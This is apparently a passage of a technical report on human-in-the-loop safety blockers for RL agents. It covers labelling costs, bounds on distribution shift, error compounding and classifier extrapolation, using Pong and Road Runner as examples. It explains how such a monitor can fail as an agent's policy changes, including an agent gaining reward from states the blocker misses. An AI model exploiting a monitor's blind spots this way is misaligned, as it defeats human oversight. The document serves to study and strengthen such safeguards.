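In the Pong experiment, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden strip, and the rate fell to about one in 100,000. Saunders and colleagues ask what would have happened if they had begun with an agent already trained in a similar game, so that catastrophes were this rare from the start.

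| | Untrained agent | Agent trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per observation (t_human) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Observations per catastrophe (ρ) | 166 | 100,000 |
| Catastrophes needed (N_cat) | 120 | 120 |
| Observations to label | 19,920 | 12,000,000 |
| Human time (C) | 4.4 hours | 111 days |

The 111-day figure does not include time for sleep. Even at the limit of 0.1 seconds per observation, a human would need two weeks. With the trained agent, a 4.4-hour session would produce an average of 0.2 catastrophes, so the human would need five sessions on average to see one.

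The formula implies that an agent that learns from less data won't necessarily need less human time. It reaches new parts of the game sooner, which saves time. But Saunders and colleagues note that it also learns sooner to avoid catastrophes, so the human may have to wait longer for enough examples of them.

Giving the few catastrophes in the data more weight doesn't supply examples of catastrophes the agent never attempted. The training for Space Invaders and Road Runner used weights that made blocked and allowed actions count equally overall, so the network couldn't do well by allowing everything.

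The formula also treats all catastrophes as interchangeable, which makes it too optimistic for a game with several kinds. If kind k needs N_k examples and occurs once in ρ_k observations, the human has to watch until the slowest kind is complete. One session collects examples of every kind at once, so

C = t_human × the largest value of ρ_k × N_k.

In Space Invaders, the estimate reached 70 hours because shots at the left barrier were common but shots at the others were extremely rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that keeps falling off ledges in the first room would provide many catastrophes and a low overall ρ, but ρ_k would be infinite for any ledge in a room it had not reached.

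### Early data or late data

The overseer therefore has to choose between early and late data. Early data take little effort to collect and contain many catastrophes, but they come from a policy that the agent will soon stop using. The policy later in training is much closer to the one the blocker will face, but it produces almost no catastrophes to learn from.

HIRL trains its blocker on data from early play. In Pong this was the right decision, because the rule about the paddle's height was the same for a beginner and an expert, and the beginner broke it often. Watching for longer would have helped only up to a point. Labelling the first 200,000 frames one by one would have taken about 44 hours, and each further catastrophe after that would have required about 22 more hours of labelling.

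*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry to a competition for simulated household robots, gives an example of early records going out of date. The team had AI agents review recordings of the robot's policy and write notes on its failures to guide an AI monitor. The team had to trim these notes during training because the policy changed and the early failures stopped occurring. The notes made no difference to the score on the two tasks where the team tested them. The team also collected human corrections and scripted recoveries, and concluded that both were probably most useful for undertrained models, since the policy later closed most of the gap by itself.

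Those notes concerned ordinary failures, but a blocker's early examples become outdated in much the same way. They stay correct but describe situations that come up less and less often. A later section examines one remedy, which is to produce dangerous examples deliberately instead of waiting for them. Abel and colleagues suggested a modest version of this, adding noise to real states while keeping their labels. That would add examples close to states the agent has visited, but none from a new room.

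### Interventions as incomplete labels

Even where the data cover a situation, the human's decision records only part of what the human knows. Pronovost and colleagues write that an intervention shows that a behaviour should stop but doesn't specify what should happen instead. How much interventions reveal depends on which actions the overseer stops. An overseer who stops every departure from the best action identifies the best policy completely, while one who stops a single bad action in a single state rules out very little. HIRL's overseers were closer to the second, since they were supposed to block catastrophes and tolerate bad play.

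A blocker does not need to know the best action, so this matters less to it than to a robot learning a task. Its difficulty is that the label "allowed" is ambiguous. An allowed action may have been excellent, or clumsy but harmless. It may also have led towards a state where an intervention became unavoidable, or the human may have reacted too late, as possibly happened in Road Runner. *MILE* (2025) notes that some earlier methods learned from an expert's decision not to intervene, but that none modelled the reasons for it.

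People may also base their decisions on information the blocker cannot see. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all. To judge each moment, it trained a separate model to estimate V*(s), the value of being in state s for a robot that acts well from then on. The robot's actions were about as good when people took over as at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions. They tended to take over after recent progress had levelled off or fallen, where progress is V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ), the change in value over the last k steps.

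If overseers of catastrophes behaved like this, they could label the same state and action differently depending on what came before. A blocker given only the current state and action would learn an average of those labels. That average would depend on the policy, because a better agent stalls less often and so triggers fewer interventions in the same state. As with a blocker given only a single picture, the shift would then no longer be pure covariate shift.

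This probably did not affect Pong much. The people in the robot study were helping a machine finish its task, and the Pong rule, "never enter the strip", is clear enough that a supervisor's patience should matter little. The risk is greater where the boundary is vague. A safety driver might tolerate a close pass from a car that has driven well all morning but take over when a clumsier car does the same.

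In simulations by Pronovost and colleagues, the method that learned only from interventions performed worse when the overseer intervened a fixed number of steps late, because the delay made it harder to tell which action had prompted the intervention.

Saunders and colleagues suggest, but did not test, collecting more than a yes or no from the human, such as an explanation of what caused the catastrophe. In their formula, this would raise t_human because each label takes longer, but it might lower N_cat because the blocker could learn the rule from fewer examples.

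## How the states an agent visits change as its policy changes

How far a later agent moves from the blocker's training states depends on how much its policy has changed and whether a different choice has lasting consequences. Even a policy that makes one different choice in a thousand steps can spend almost a tenth of its time in states the old policy never entered.

### The discounted visitation distribution

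Theorists usually work with a version of the visitation distribution that gives more weight to early steps. Let γ (gamma) be the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which the agent's training shrinks the value of a reward for each step of delay. The discounted visitation distribution of a policy π is

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where P(sₜ = s | π) is the probability that the agent is in state s after t steps. To picture this, suppose that a coin flip ends the run with probability 1 − γ before each step. Then d_π(s) is the probability that the run ends in state s. With γ = 0.99, the value that Saunders and colleagues used for their Atari agents, such a run lasts 99 steps on average. Multiplying d_π(s) by the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s gives the discounted form of P(s, a).

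The total-variation distance, D_TV, is the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The L1 distance, written ‖·‖₁, is the same sum without the halving.

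### How small differences in action choice add up

An agent walks down a long corridor with a door beside every step. Its old policy is always to walk straight on. Its new policy is the same, except that at each step the agent goes through the door with probability 0.001, and the doors lock behind it. At each point in the corridor, the two policies' action distributions differ by only 0.001 in total variation. But under the new policy, the agent has left the corridor with probability 1 − 0.999ᵗ after t steps, which is 9.5% after 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, it spends 9.0% of its discounted time behind the doors, compared with none under the old policy.

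If every door led straight back into the corridor, that share would be about 0.1%. The policy change is the same in both cases, but its effects accumulate in only one of them.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a general limit on this accumulation. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

‖d_π′ − d_π‖₁ ≤ (2γ / (1 − γ)) × α.

Here α is the total-variation distance between the two policies' action choices, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The proof starts from an exact identity. Let M and M′ be the matrices of probabilities for moving from one state to another under the old and new policies, and let I be the identity matrix. Then

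d_π′ − d_π = γ (I + γM′ + γ²M′² + …) (M′ − M) d_π.

The product (M′ − M) d_π is the difference between the state distributions that the new and old policies produce after one step from the old policy's states. The absolute values of its entries add up to at most 2α, because the same action in the same state has the same consequences under both policies. The long bracket carries this difference forward through all later steps. A transition matrix moves probability around without adding any, so the bracket can multiply the difference by at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying the factors gives the bound.

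Earlier results used the largest difference between the policies in any state. The average is more useful here because it ignores differences in states that the old policy never visits. The new policy can reach those states only by first acting differently from the old one in a state that the old policy does visit.

### How much the blocker's error can grow

A blocker judges state-action pairs, so its inputs also change when the agent acts differently in a familiar state. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) splits the distance between two state-action distributions into one part for the actions and another for the states. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) takes the same route from policies to states and then to pairs. The action part is at most α, and the state part is at most half of Achiam and colleagues' L1 bound, so

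D_TV(P₁, P₀) ≤ α + γα/(1 − γ) = α/(1 − γ).

Let E₀ and E₁ be the blocker's total error on the old and new policies' pairs. Its error e(s, a) on any pair lies between 0 and 1, so the difference E₁ − E₀, which is the sum of (P₁ − P₀) × e, is largest when the blocker is wrong about exactly those pairs that have become more common. That sum is then the total-variation distance, and therefore

E₁ ≤ E₀ + α/(1 − γ).

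With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the added term is 0.1. A blocker that misclassified one pair in 10,000 at handover could later misclassify about one in ten.

This is an upper bound on the error, not a prediction. The error would be that large only if most of the changed choices led the agent to new states from which it could not return to familiar ones, and the blocker were wrong in nearly every state it had not been trained on. The Pong blocker was far from this case because the only features that affected its decisions, the paddle's height and the proposed action, mostly stayed similar to those in its training data.

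Real policies change by much more than 0.001. Schaul and colleagues measured the same average distance for Double DQN on Atari games and found that a single learning update changes the preferred action in about 9% of states. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. For an α of 0.09, the bound is 9, which is uninformative because a total-variation distance cannot exceed 1.

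A large α does not prove that the agent is visiting new states. In Pong, each update still changed about 5% of the agent's preferred actions after its play had stopped improving, which suggests that many of the changes had little effect on the game. These changes may even help a blocker. Atari games are nearly deterministic, so a fixed policy without random actions would produce a very narrow set of experiences. Schaul and colleagues found that constant policy change broadens these experiences enough for many agents to learn without added randomness. A few hours of supervised play therefore contain states from many slightly different policies.

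Setting γ = 0.99 also understates the shift, because half of the weight falls on the first 69 steps, while an overseer cares as much about a catastrophe at step 900 as one at step 9. If every step of a 1,000-step episode counts equally, the agent in the corridor spends 37% of its time behind the locked doors, and the general limit for the same α is about 50%.

As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the bound grows without limit. For agents judged on their long-run average reward, *ACPO* (2023) replaces γ with a quantity based on the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, which reflect how quickly the influence of past states fades. The shift stays small if the environment soon returns the agent to its usual states, but not if obstacles such as locked doors prevent that return.

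### Why the old data cannot settle the question

A bound of 0.1 or 0.5 leaves a wide range, so a developer would prefer to estimate the later error from the existing data. Weighting the old errors by the density ratio, as in the curve-fitting experiment, seems to offer a way. Where P₀ is not zero, dividing and multiplying by it gives

E₁ = Σ P₀(s, a) × w(s, a) × e(s, a), with w(s, a) = P₁(s, a) / P₀(s, a).

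The later error is therefore an average over the old data, with each pair weighted by its density ratio w. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies this identity to reward models, which learn to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The identity suits this case well because a language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so w is always finite, and it can be calculated from the two models' outputs.

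Neither advantage carries over to a blocker. The density ratio depends on the environment as well as on the policies, so it can't be computed from the agent's network alone. It can also be infinite. An A3C agent gives every action some probability, but P₀ is zero in any state that can only be reached through an action the human always blocks.

Researchers who estimate a new policy's performance from an old policy's records have studied this gap for single decisions. According to *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), reweighting requires the old policy to assign some probability to every action the new one might take. Otherwise, the records contain no information about the rewards of the missing actions, as *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) points out. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*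 (2021) gives the resulting bias as the expected reward from those actions.

The same reasoning splits the blocker's later error into two parts. Call a pair novel if P₀ is zero for it and familiar otherwise. Let P₁(novel) be the share of the later policy's pairs that are novel, and e_novel the blocker's average error on them. Then

E₁ = (sum of P₀ × w × e over familiar pairs) + P₁(novel) × e_novel.

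Perfectly reweighting unlimited old data recovers only the part of the later error that comes from familiar pairs. If w is at most K on those pairs, that part is at most K × E₀. Suppose the blocker's error at handover is 0.0001, familiar pairs become at most ten times as common, and 5% of the later policy's pairs are novel. Familiar pairs then contribute at most 0.001 to the later error. Novel pairs contribute between 0 and 0.05, depending on how the classifier generalises, and the old data cannot narrow that range.

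A region that the early agent can reach but rarely visits can also cause this problem. If the early agent visits a region once in 10,000 frames, a dataset of 20,000 frames will contain about two examples of it. If a later policy spends a fifth of its time there, the estimate for a fifth of the blocker's work would be based on those two frames.

### How fast a rare region can become common

A state that an agent reaches in one episode in a million may not be safe to ignore, because training can make it much more common. The probability of an episode depends on the product of the probabilities of many choices, and training can change all of them at once.

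Suppose that reaching a ledge requires the right turn at ten junctions, and the early agent takes each one 25% of the time. It reaches the ledge in 0.25¹⁰ of its episodes, or about one in a million. A later agent that takes each turn 84% of the time reaches it in 17% of its episodes. Making each right turn about 3.4 times as likely has made reaching the ledge more than 180,000 times as likely.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives a general limit on how much the visited states can change. Let Q₀ and Q₁ be the probabilities of whole episodes under the old and new policies. The divergence is the average of ln(Q₁/Q₀) over the new policy's episodes, measured in nats. If it is 2 nats, an episode of the new policy is typically about 7.4 (e²) times as likely under that policy as under the old one.

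By a result called the data-processing inequality, summarising the episodes can't increase the divergence between them. Take the simplest summary, whether or not an episode entered a certain region, and let p and q be the old and new probabilities that it did. Then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(Q₁ ‖ Q₀).

For a region that the old policy reaches in one episode in a million, solving for the largest possible q gives the following limits.

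| KL divergence between episodes (nats) | Largest share of new episodes that enter the region |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 76% |

A policy can reach these limits if its own choices determine whether the agent enters the region. The limit is only somewhat lower for a rarer region, because it depends on p mainly through the logarithm of p. If the old policy reaches the region in one episode in a billion, the limit at 2 nats is still 11%, down from 18%.

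Two nats is a small divergence for a long episode. When the environment stays the same, the divergence between episodes is the sum of the divergences between action choices at each step, so two nats over 1,000 steps averages 0.002 nats per step. The algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, which is designed to keep an agent close to its safety limits throughout training, restricts each update to an average of 0.01 nats per step. If the same average held along the new policy's own episodes, a single update could produce a divergence of 10 nats over their longest episodes, which ran for 1,000 steps. That would allow the share of episodes that reach the region to rise from one in a million to 76%.

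The visitation bound doesn't usefully limit the shift here either. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.01 nats means α is at most about 0.07. With their discount factor of 0.995, α/(1 − γ) is about 14, far above the maximum possible distance of 1. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that updates small enough for their strict guarantee would be too small in practice.

An arbitrary change of policy would rarely concentrate all of its divergence in one region of states. Reinforcement learning is more likely to do so because it raises the probability of whatever earns reward, as it did with the deaths in the corner in Road Runner.

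### The shift that a miss causes

All of these limits assume that the environment responds the same way before and after the policy changes. This is only partly true under HIRL. Saunders and colleagues note that frequent blocking in effect changes the game's transition function, and the function changes again when a blocker misses actions that the human would have stopped. A miss could therefore lead to states that never occurred under human supervision, even if the agent stopped learning at handover.

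The theory of such errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. Let ε be the program's error rate on the states that the expert visits, and T the number of steps in an episode. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if the penalty at each step is at most 1, the program's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because mistakes can compound.

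Until its first mistake, the program sees the same states as the expert, so the chance of making any mistake during the episode is at most Tε. After that mistake, it may reach states the expert never visited and be wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε. If mistakes never led to unfamiliar states, the bound would be only Tε.

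*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which errors grow this way. A classifier predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it, and it is wrong once in 10,000 times when given the correct previous item. At that rate, it would average 0.1 mistakes over 1,000 items. When it is given its own previous prediction instead, the paper's formula puts the average at about 47. One wrong prediction makes the following ones wrong too, until another error reverses the first.

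How much this matters for a blocker depends on what follows a miss. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTε, where ε is the error rate on the program's own states. The factor u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. For a blocker, u would be the number of catastrophes that follow from one miss even if a competent human took over immediately.

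If the catastrophe ends the episode, u is 1. In Pong, u is also about 1 if moving up soon takes the paddle out of the forbidden strip. For a car that has mounted a crowded pavement, u could be much larger. But a developer can learn this version of ε only by having a human label the states that the blocker's own decisions produce.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, based on whether the learner can represent the expert's rule exactly and whether the expert visits every state that the learner will visit. K is again the largest density ratio, here between the learner's states and the expert's.

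| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's rule? | Density ratio | Limit on the added cost of simple copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Does not matter | Close to zero with enough data |
| "Goldilocks" | No | At most K | The smaller of TKuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | Infinite in some states | T²ε |

Errors do not always compound in practice. Spencer and colleagues tested simple copying on seven simulated control tasks, with 25 expert demonstrations each, and it nearly matched the expert on almost all of them. On a hopping-robot task, for example, it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. They concluded that these standard tests belong to the easy regime and do not represent problems such as self-driving, where engineers have repeatedly seen errors compound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) examines whether the gap between quadratic and linear error growth is fundamental.

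The Road Runner blocker was in the hard regime. Its input was a single image, so it could not represent the human's rule exactly. It also had little data, whereas the theory of the three regimes assumes an unlimited amount. The density ratio was infinite or effectively infinite, both for states reachable only through a blocked action and for later levels.

Pong was closer to the easy regime, since even a tiny network can represent a rule about one coordinate. But this regime is less safe for a blocker than for an imitator. An imitator that makes no mistakes on the expert's states never leaves them, whereas an agent keeps learning and can reach new states even if its blocker made no mistakes on the early ones. The blocker may then make mistakes, because the rule it learned can match the correct rule on every state-action pair the early agent produces and still differ on later ones.

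Some blockers might fall into the Goldilocks regime. For that, the early agent would have to reach every relevant state with some small probability, and it would have to return to familiar states after a catastrophe. But when u is 1, the Goldilocks limit improves on T²ε only if K is smaller than T, which is not the case if episodes last 1,000 steps and a region becomes 2,000 times as common. For a blocker, K can also keep growing for as long as the agent trains.

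In the hard regime, Spencer and colleagues consider the learner's need for repeated access to the expert unavoidable. In HIRL, that access ends at handover.

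## What a classifier outputs on states unlike its training data

The limits on a blocker's later error do not determine e_novel, the blocker's average error on state-action pairs that the early agent never produced. Covariate shift does harm only if the blocker has learned something other than the human's rule, because a blocker that has learned the rule exactly makes no errors however far the agent moves from its early states.

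### How a blocker can fit its data and still be wrong

The simplest cause is too little data. With 120 catastrophes to learn from, a network can only roughly locate the boundary between a near miss and a collision. More frames from the same early agent would help with this.

A model can also be too simple to express the rule. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. However much data there is, the line must be wrong somewhere, and it will usually be most wrong where examples are scarce. If later inputs come mostly from that region, a different line would fit them better. In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed weighting training examples by their density ratios to handle this case. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*,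 shows that the effect of weighting depends on the model, using two crescents of points that no straight line can separate. A straight boundary made more of its errors on whichever crescent had the smaller weight, while a network with 64 hidden units separated the crescents completely under every weighting.

The problem with a flexible network is instead that several rules may fit its training data equally well. Suppose that in the supervised frames of Road Runner, the coyote came near the bird only when both were at road height. A network could then learn to block every move that brings the bird close to the coyote, or only those that do so at road height. The two rules agree on every frame the human labelled, so they have the same training loss and the same held-out score. But when the coyote catches the bird at the top of the screen, the narrower rule fails to block the fatal move. Density-ratio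 weights can't help choose between the rules, because both have zero error on every training frame, so their weighted error is also zero. Nobody has examined which rule the failed Road Runner blocker learned, so this example is only an illustration.

Researchers call the narrower rule a shortcut. It relies on a feature, such as the background of a photograph, that accompanies the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains why classifiers rely on shortcuts even when the true rule is easy to learn.

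Which rule a network learns seems to depend partly on how prominent each feature is. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a project that used an automated research system from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a language model learned to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. When tested on English code and Spanish prose, it sorted them by language. The project ran 1,326 such tests on pairs of features, using 37 features in all, and gave each feature a strength score similar to a chess rating. For fine-tuned models, in which training adjusts the whole network, the scores predicted which feature the model would use in 92.4% of pairs. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest.

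The project's author is about 80% confident that the overall story is right. The project did not test blockers, but if the story also holds for them, a blocker will tend to learn some obvious feature that accompanies danger in the early data instead of the danger itself.

### The drift toward a constant output

When a state unlike the training data still contains features the network learned to detect, a shortcut can determine the output. But the output often moves toward a constant when the state contains few of those features.

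Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this constant the optimal constant solution. It is the best single answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input, that is, the value f that minimises

(1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where L is the loss and the yᵢ are the N training labels. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it is simply the share of each class in the training data.

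The researchers trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs, faces, skin lesions and product reviews. They then tested the networks on shifted inputs, such as sketches in place of photographs or lesions from patients in another country. They measured how much each test set differed from the training set by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 meant that the classifier did no better than chance, and a score of 1 meant that it separated them perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant. This held for three loss functions and for both image and text networks. The product-review result is weaker evidence, because the researchers made that shift larger by keeping only reviews that the network had misclassified.

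Some of the networks predicted both a number and its margin of error. On inputs unlike the training data, the predicted margin grew toward the value that the constant solution would give, so the outputs were not simply shrinking.

The drift starts within the network's individual layers. Each layer receives a list of features φ from the layer before and computes σ(Wφ + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of bias terms that don't depend on the input, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Familiar inputs produce features that lie mostly in the few directions W responds to strongly. When the input is unfamiliar, more of φ lies outside those directions, so Wφ is smaller. The shrinkage builds up from layer to layer until the bias terms determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result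 was close to the optimal constant.

They also found two exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool a classifier, the features became larger than those of ordinary digits and the outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from their faces gave higher estimates as the researchers added more speckled noise to a picture, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

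A drift toward a low constant would explain why the Pong blocker's output for "down" fell inside the forbidden strip. But it also blocked "up" moves there, which looks more like a learned rule that a low paddle is dangerous whatever the action.

### How class weights and the threshold set the default

For a blocker, the constant acts as a default answer for very strange states. Let π be the share of catastrophes in the training data. A constant output p has an average loss of

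−π log p − (1 − π) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = π. In the Pong data one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and Saunders and colleagues list no class weights for that blocker, so its default should be about 0.6%. If each catastrophe counts w times as much as a safe action during training, the best constant becomes wπ / (wπ + 1 − π). With w = 165, the two classes count equally and the default is 50%.

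The following table shows what a blocker would do with a state so strange that its output reaches the constant.

| Weight on each catastrophe | Default output | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | Allows | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| 10 | 5.7% | Allows | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| 165 | 50% | Borderline | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

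Even with a threshold as low as 0.01, the blocker would let through every action in such a state if it were trained without class weights. The direction of its error depends on whether the threshold is above or below the classifier's default output. Weights and thresholds are largely interchangeable here. Weighting catastrophes by 165 adds ln 165, about 5.1, to the log-odds of an ideal classifier's output, so a 50% threshold with the weights corresponds to a 0.6% threshold without them.

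The true default may be somewhat higher than these figures. Kang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network, the final bias term depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It matches the best constant if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset. In Pong, catastrophes probably make up a much larger share of those examples than the 0.6% they make up of the whole dataset, because most safe frames show the paddle far from the strip.

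A developer can also make a network more cautious by changing what it predicts. Kang and colleagues tested this on a task where the network scored 1 point for naming the right class, lost 4 for naming a wrong one, and scored 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess scores −3.5 points on average. A network that predicted the points for each option therefore abstained more often as the images became less like its training data. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained and scored much lower on unfamiliar images.

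A blocker could predict the penalty for each of its two decisions in the same way. If the penalty is C for a miss and 1 for a false positive, the constant predictions for the Pong data are C/166 for allowing an action and 165/166 for blocking it. The blocker then blocks by default when C is greater than 165.

Blocking unfamiliar states by default also keeps the agent out of harmless ones. HIRL's practice of gradually raising the threshold could undo this caution. Once the threshold exceeds the blocker's default output for unfamiliar states, the blocker starts to allow them, and the held-out score would not reveal the change.

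### Whether class weights last

Class weights may also have less effect on the default than the formula implies. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class counting up to 256 times as much as the other. They tested the networks on new pictures of cats and dogs, on pictures from eight other classes, and on random noise. Early in training, the networks favoured the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights made no clear difference on any of these images.

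The likely reason is that once a network classifies every training example correctly, it has no errors left to balance between the classes. Further training then moves the boundary toward the position with the widest gap on both sides, which depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. A penalty on large network weights restored some of the effect of the class weights, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Vo's replication found the same. Byrd and Lipton also found that leaving out examples of one class had a lasting effect, unlike giving them less weight.

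The networks labelled almost all of the random noise "cat", whatever the class weights. A blocker with balanced classes and the default threshold of 0.5 could label unfamiliar states "safe" just as consistently, which is another reason to set the threshold well below 0.5.

### What this implies for Road Runner

Saunders and colleagues list class weights for the Road Runner blocker, but these may apply only to the later, corrected version, because the same list mentions labels cleaned by hand. The paper does not say whether the blocker that failed also used class weights.

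If it did not, its default output was probably low, since deaths were rare early in training. Drift alone could then explain why the blocker let the bird die in the corner.

If the blocker was trained with loss weights, the explanation depends on whether they still had an effect at the end of training. The blocker used dropout, and the paper lists no penalty on large parameters, so the effect could have faded. But such a small network may never have fitted all of its partly mislabelled data, in which case the effect would have lasted. The blocker's default output would then have been near 50%, and a low threshold should have blocked moves in a corner it didn't recognise. The network must therefore have rated the fatal moves as safe because of a shortcut or the wrong labels, unless the rule for replacing blocked actions let them through.

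If the scores for all actions have drifted close to the same constant, that rule's choice of the lowest-scoring action is almost arbitrary, because the small differences between scores carry little information about which action is safe. A cautious default therefore protects the agent only if a known safe action is available, as "up" was in Pong.

### Near-certainty far from the training data

An older theorem seems to contradict the drift toward a constant. It concerns networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such a network assigns almost all the probability to one class when the input is far enough from the data in nearly any direction.

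A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiply an input x by a growing number k. From some point on, kx stays in a single region, and for a classifier with two classes the log-odds there are

k(v · x) + c,

where v and c are fixed for that region. Unless v · x happens to be exactly zero, the log-odds grow without limit in one direction or the other, and the output approaches 0 or 1.

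Pictures can't grow like this because a pixel has a maximum brightness, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to them. Their measurements on pictures agree with the drift that Kang and colleagues found. A network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object gave its preferred class an average probability of 0.95 on new photographs of the same kinds, and between 0.74 and 0.83 on other photographs, on house numbers and on random noise. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the average was 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters and 0.46 on noise. But when the researchers adjusted the noise to make the networks as confident as possible, both reached 1.00.

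The theorem and the drift describe different ways an input can differ from the training data. Scaling up an input enlarges the features that the network responds to, so the output becomes extreme. Most strange pictures contain less of those features, so the bias terms largely determine the output. A deliberate search finds inputs that look strange to a person but strongly activate the network. For a blocker that sees only a screen, strange pictures and inputs found by search are the relevant cases. A blocker that receives a car's speed as a number could also encounter scaled-up inputs, and its predictions could become nearly certain at speeds far above any in its training data.

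The drift was also incomplete, since none of these averages came close to 0.1, the probability of a blind guess among ten equally common classes. The digit network remained most confident on letters, which look most like digits. The corner in Road Runner is probably a similar case, because it shows the same bird and coyote in a new place, so the rule the network learned may matter more there than its default.

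Hein and colleagues trained the photograph network to have as little confidence as possible on noise, which lowered its average confidence there to 0.10. But its average confidence stayed at 0.76 on photographs of other kinds of object, which resembled its training data.

A threshold also works as intended only if an output of 1% means a risk of about 1%. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares networks' confidence with their accuracy and reports a much larger mismatch on two shifted image datasets than on images like their training data. A threshold that was safe at handover may therefore allow much larger risks later.

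### What accuracy on familiar data predicts

A developer at handover has only the held-out score, but a better score often means better performance on unfamiliar data too. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on unfamiliar data against its accuracy on familiar data, using a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. The models lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for one new version of a standard photograph test, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Training for longer or with more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

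They explain the pattern with a simple mathematical model in which two classes form round clouds of points and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. In many dimensions, the two accuracies are then related by approximately

Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) = r × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and r depends on the shift. With r = 0.7, the value in one of their simulations, a familiar accuracy of 99% corresponds to 94.8% on unfamiliar data, and 99.9% corresponds to 98.5%. Cutting the familiar error to a tenth reduces the unfamiliar error only to about 30% of what it was.

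The pattern has exceptions, including one that resembles a blocker's task. On a test of recognising tumours in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored between 50% (chance) and 95% on samples from a new one. The theory also requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can break down if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. An agent that earns reward from a blocker's misses similarly pushes the blocker's inputs toward states it misses, even though the agent doesn't know how the blocker works.

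Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that even when the line holds over a whole test set, the relation can be reversed for large groups of inputs within it. They searched standard test sets for examples on which models with higher familiar accuracy did worse. In a set of 71,433 chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 for a selection of 55,000. They chose the examples using some models and measured the correlation on others, so they were not just fitting chance patterns. The examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, which suggests that the selected examples were not simply the hardest ones.

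*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy to test sets in which the shortcuts don't change in a harmful way. If so, the correlation is weak evidence that a blocker will stay accurate, since a later policy may visit the states in which the blocker's shortcut fails.

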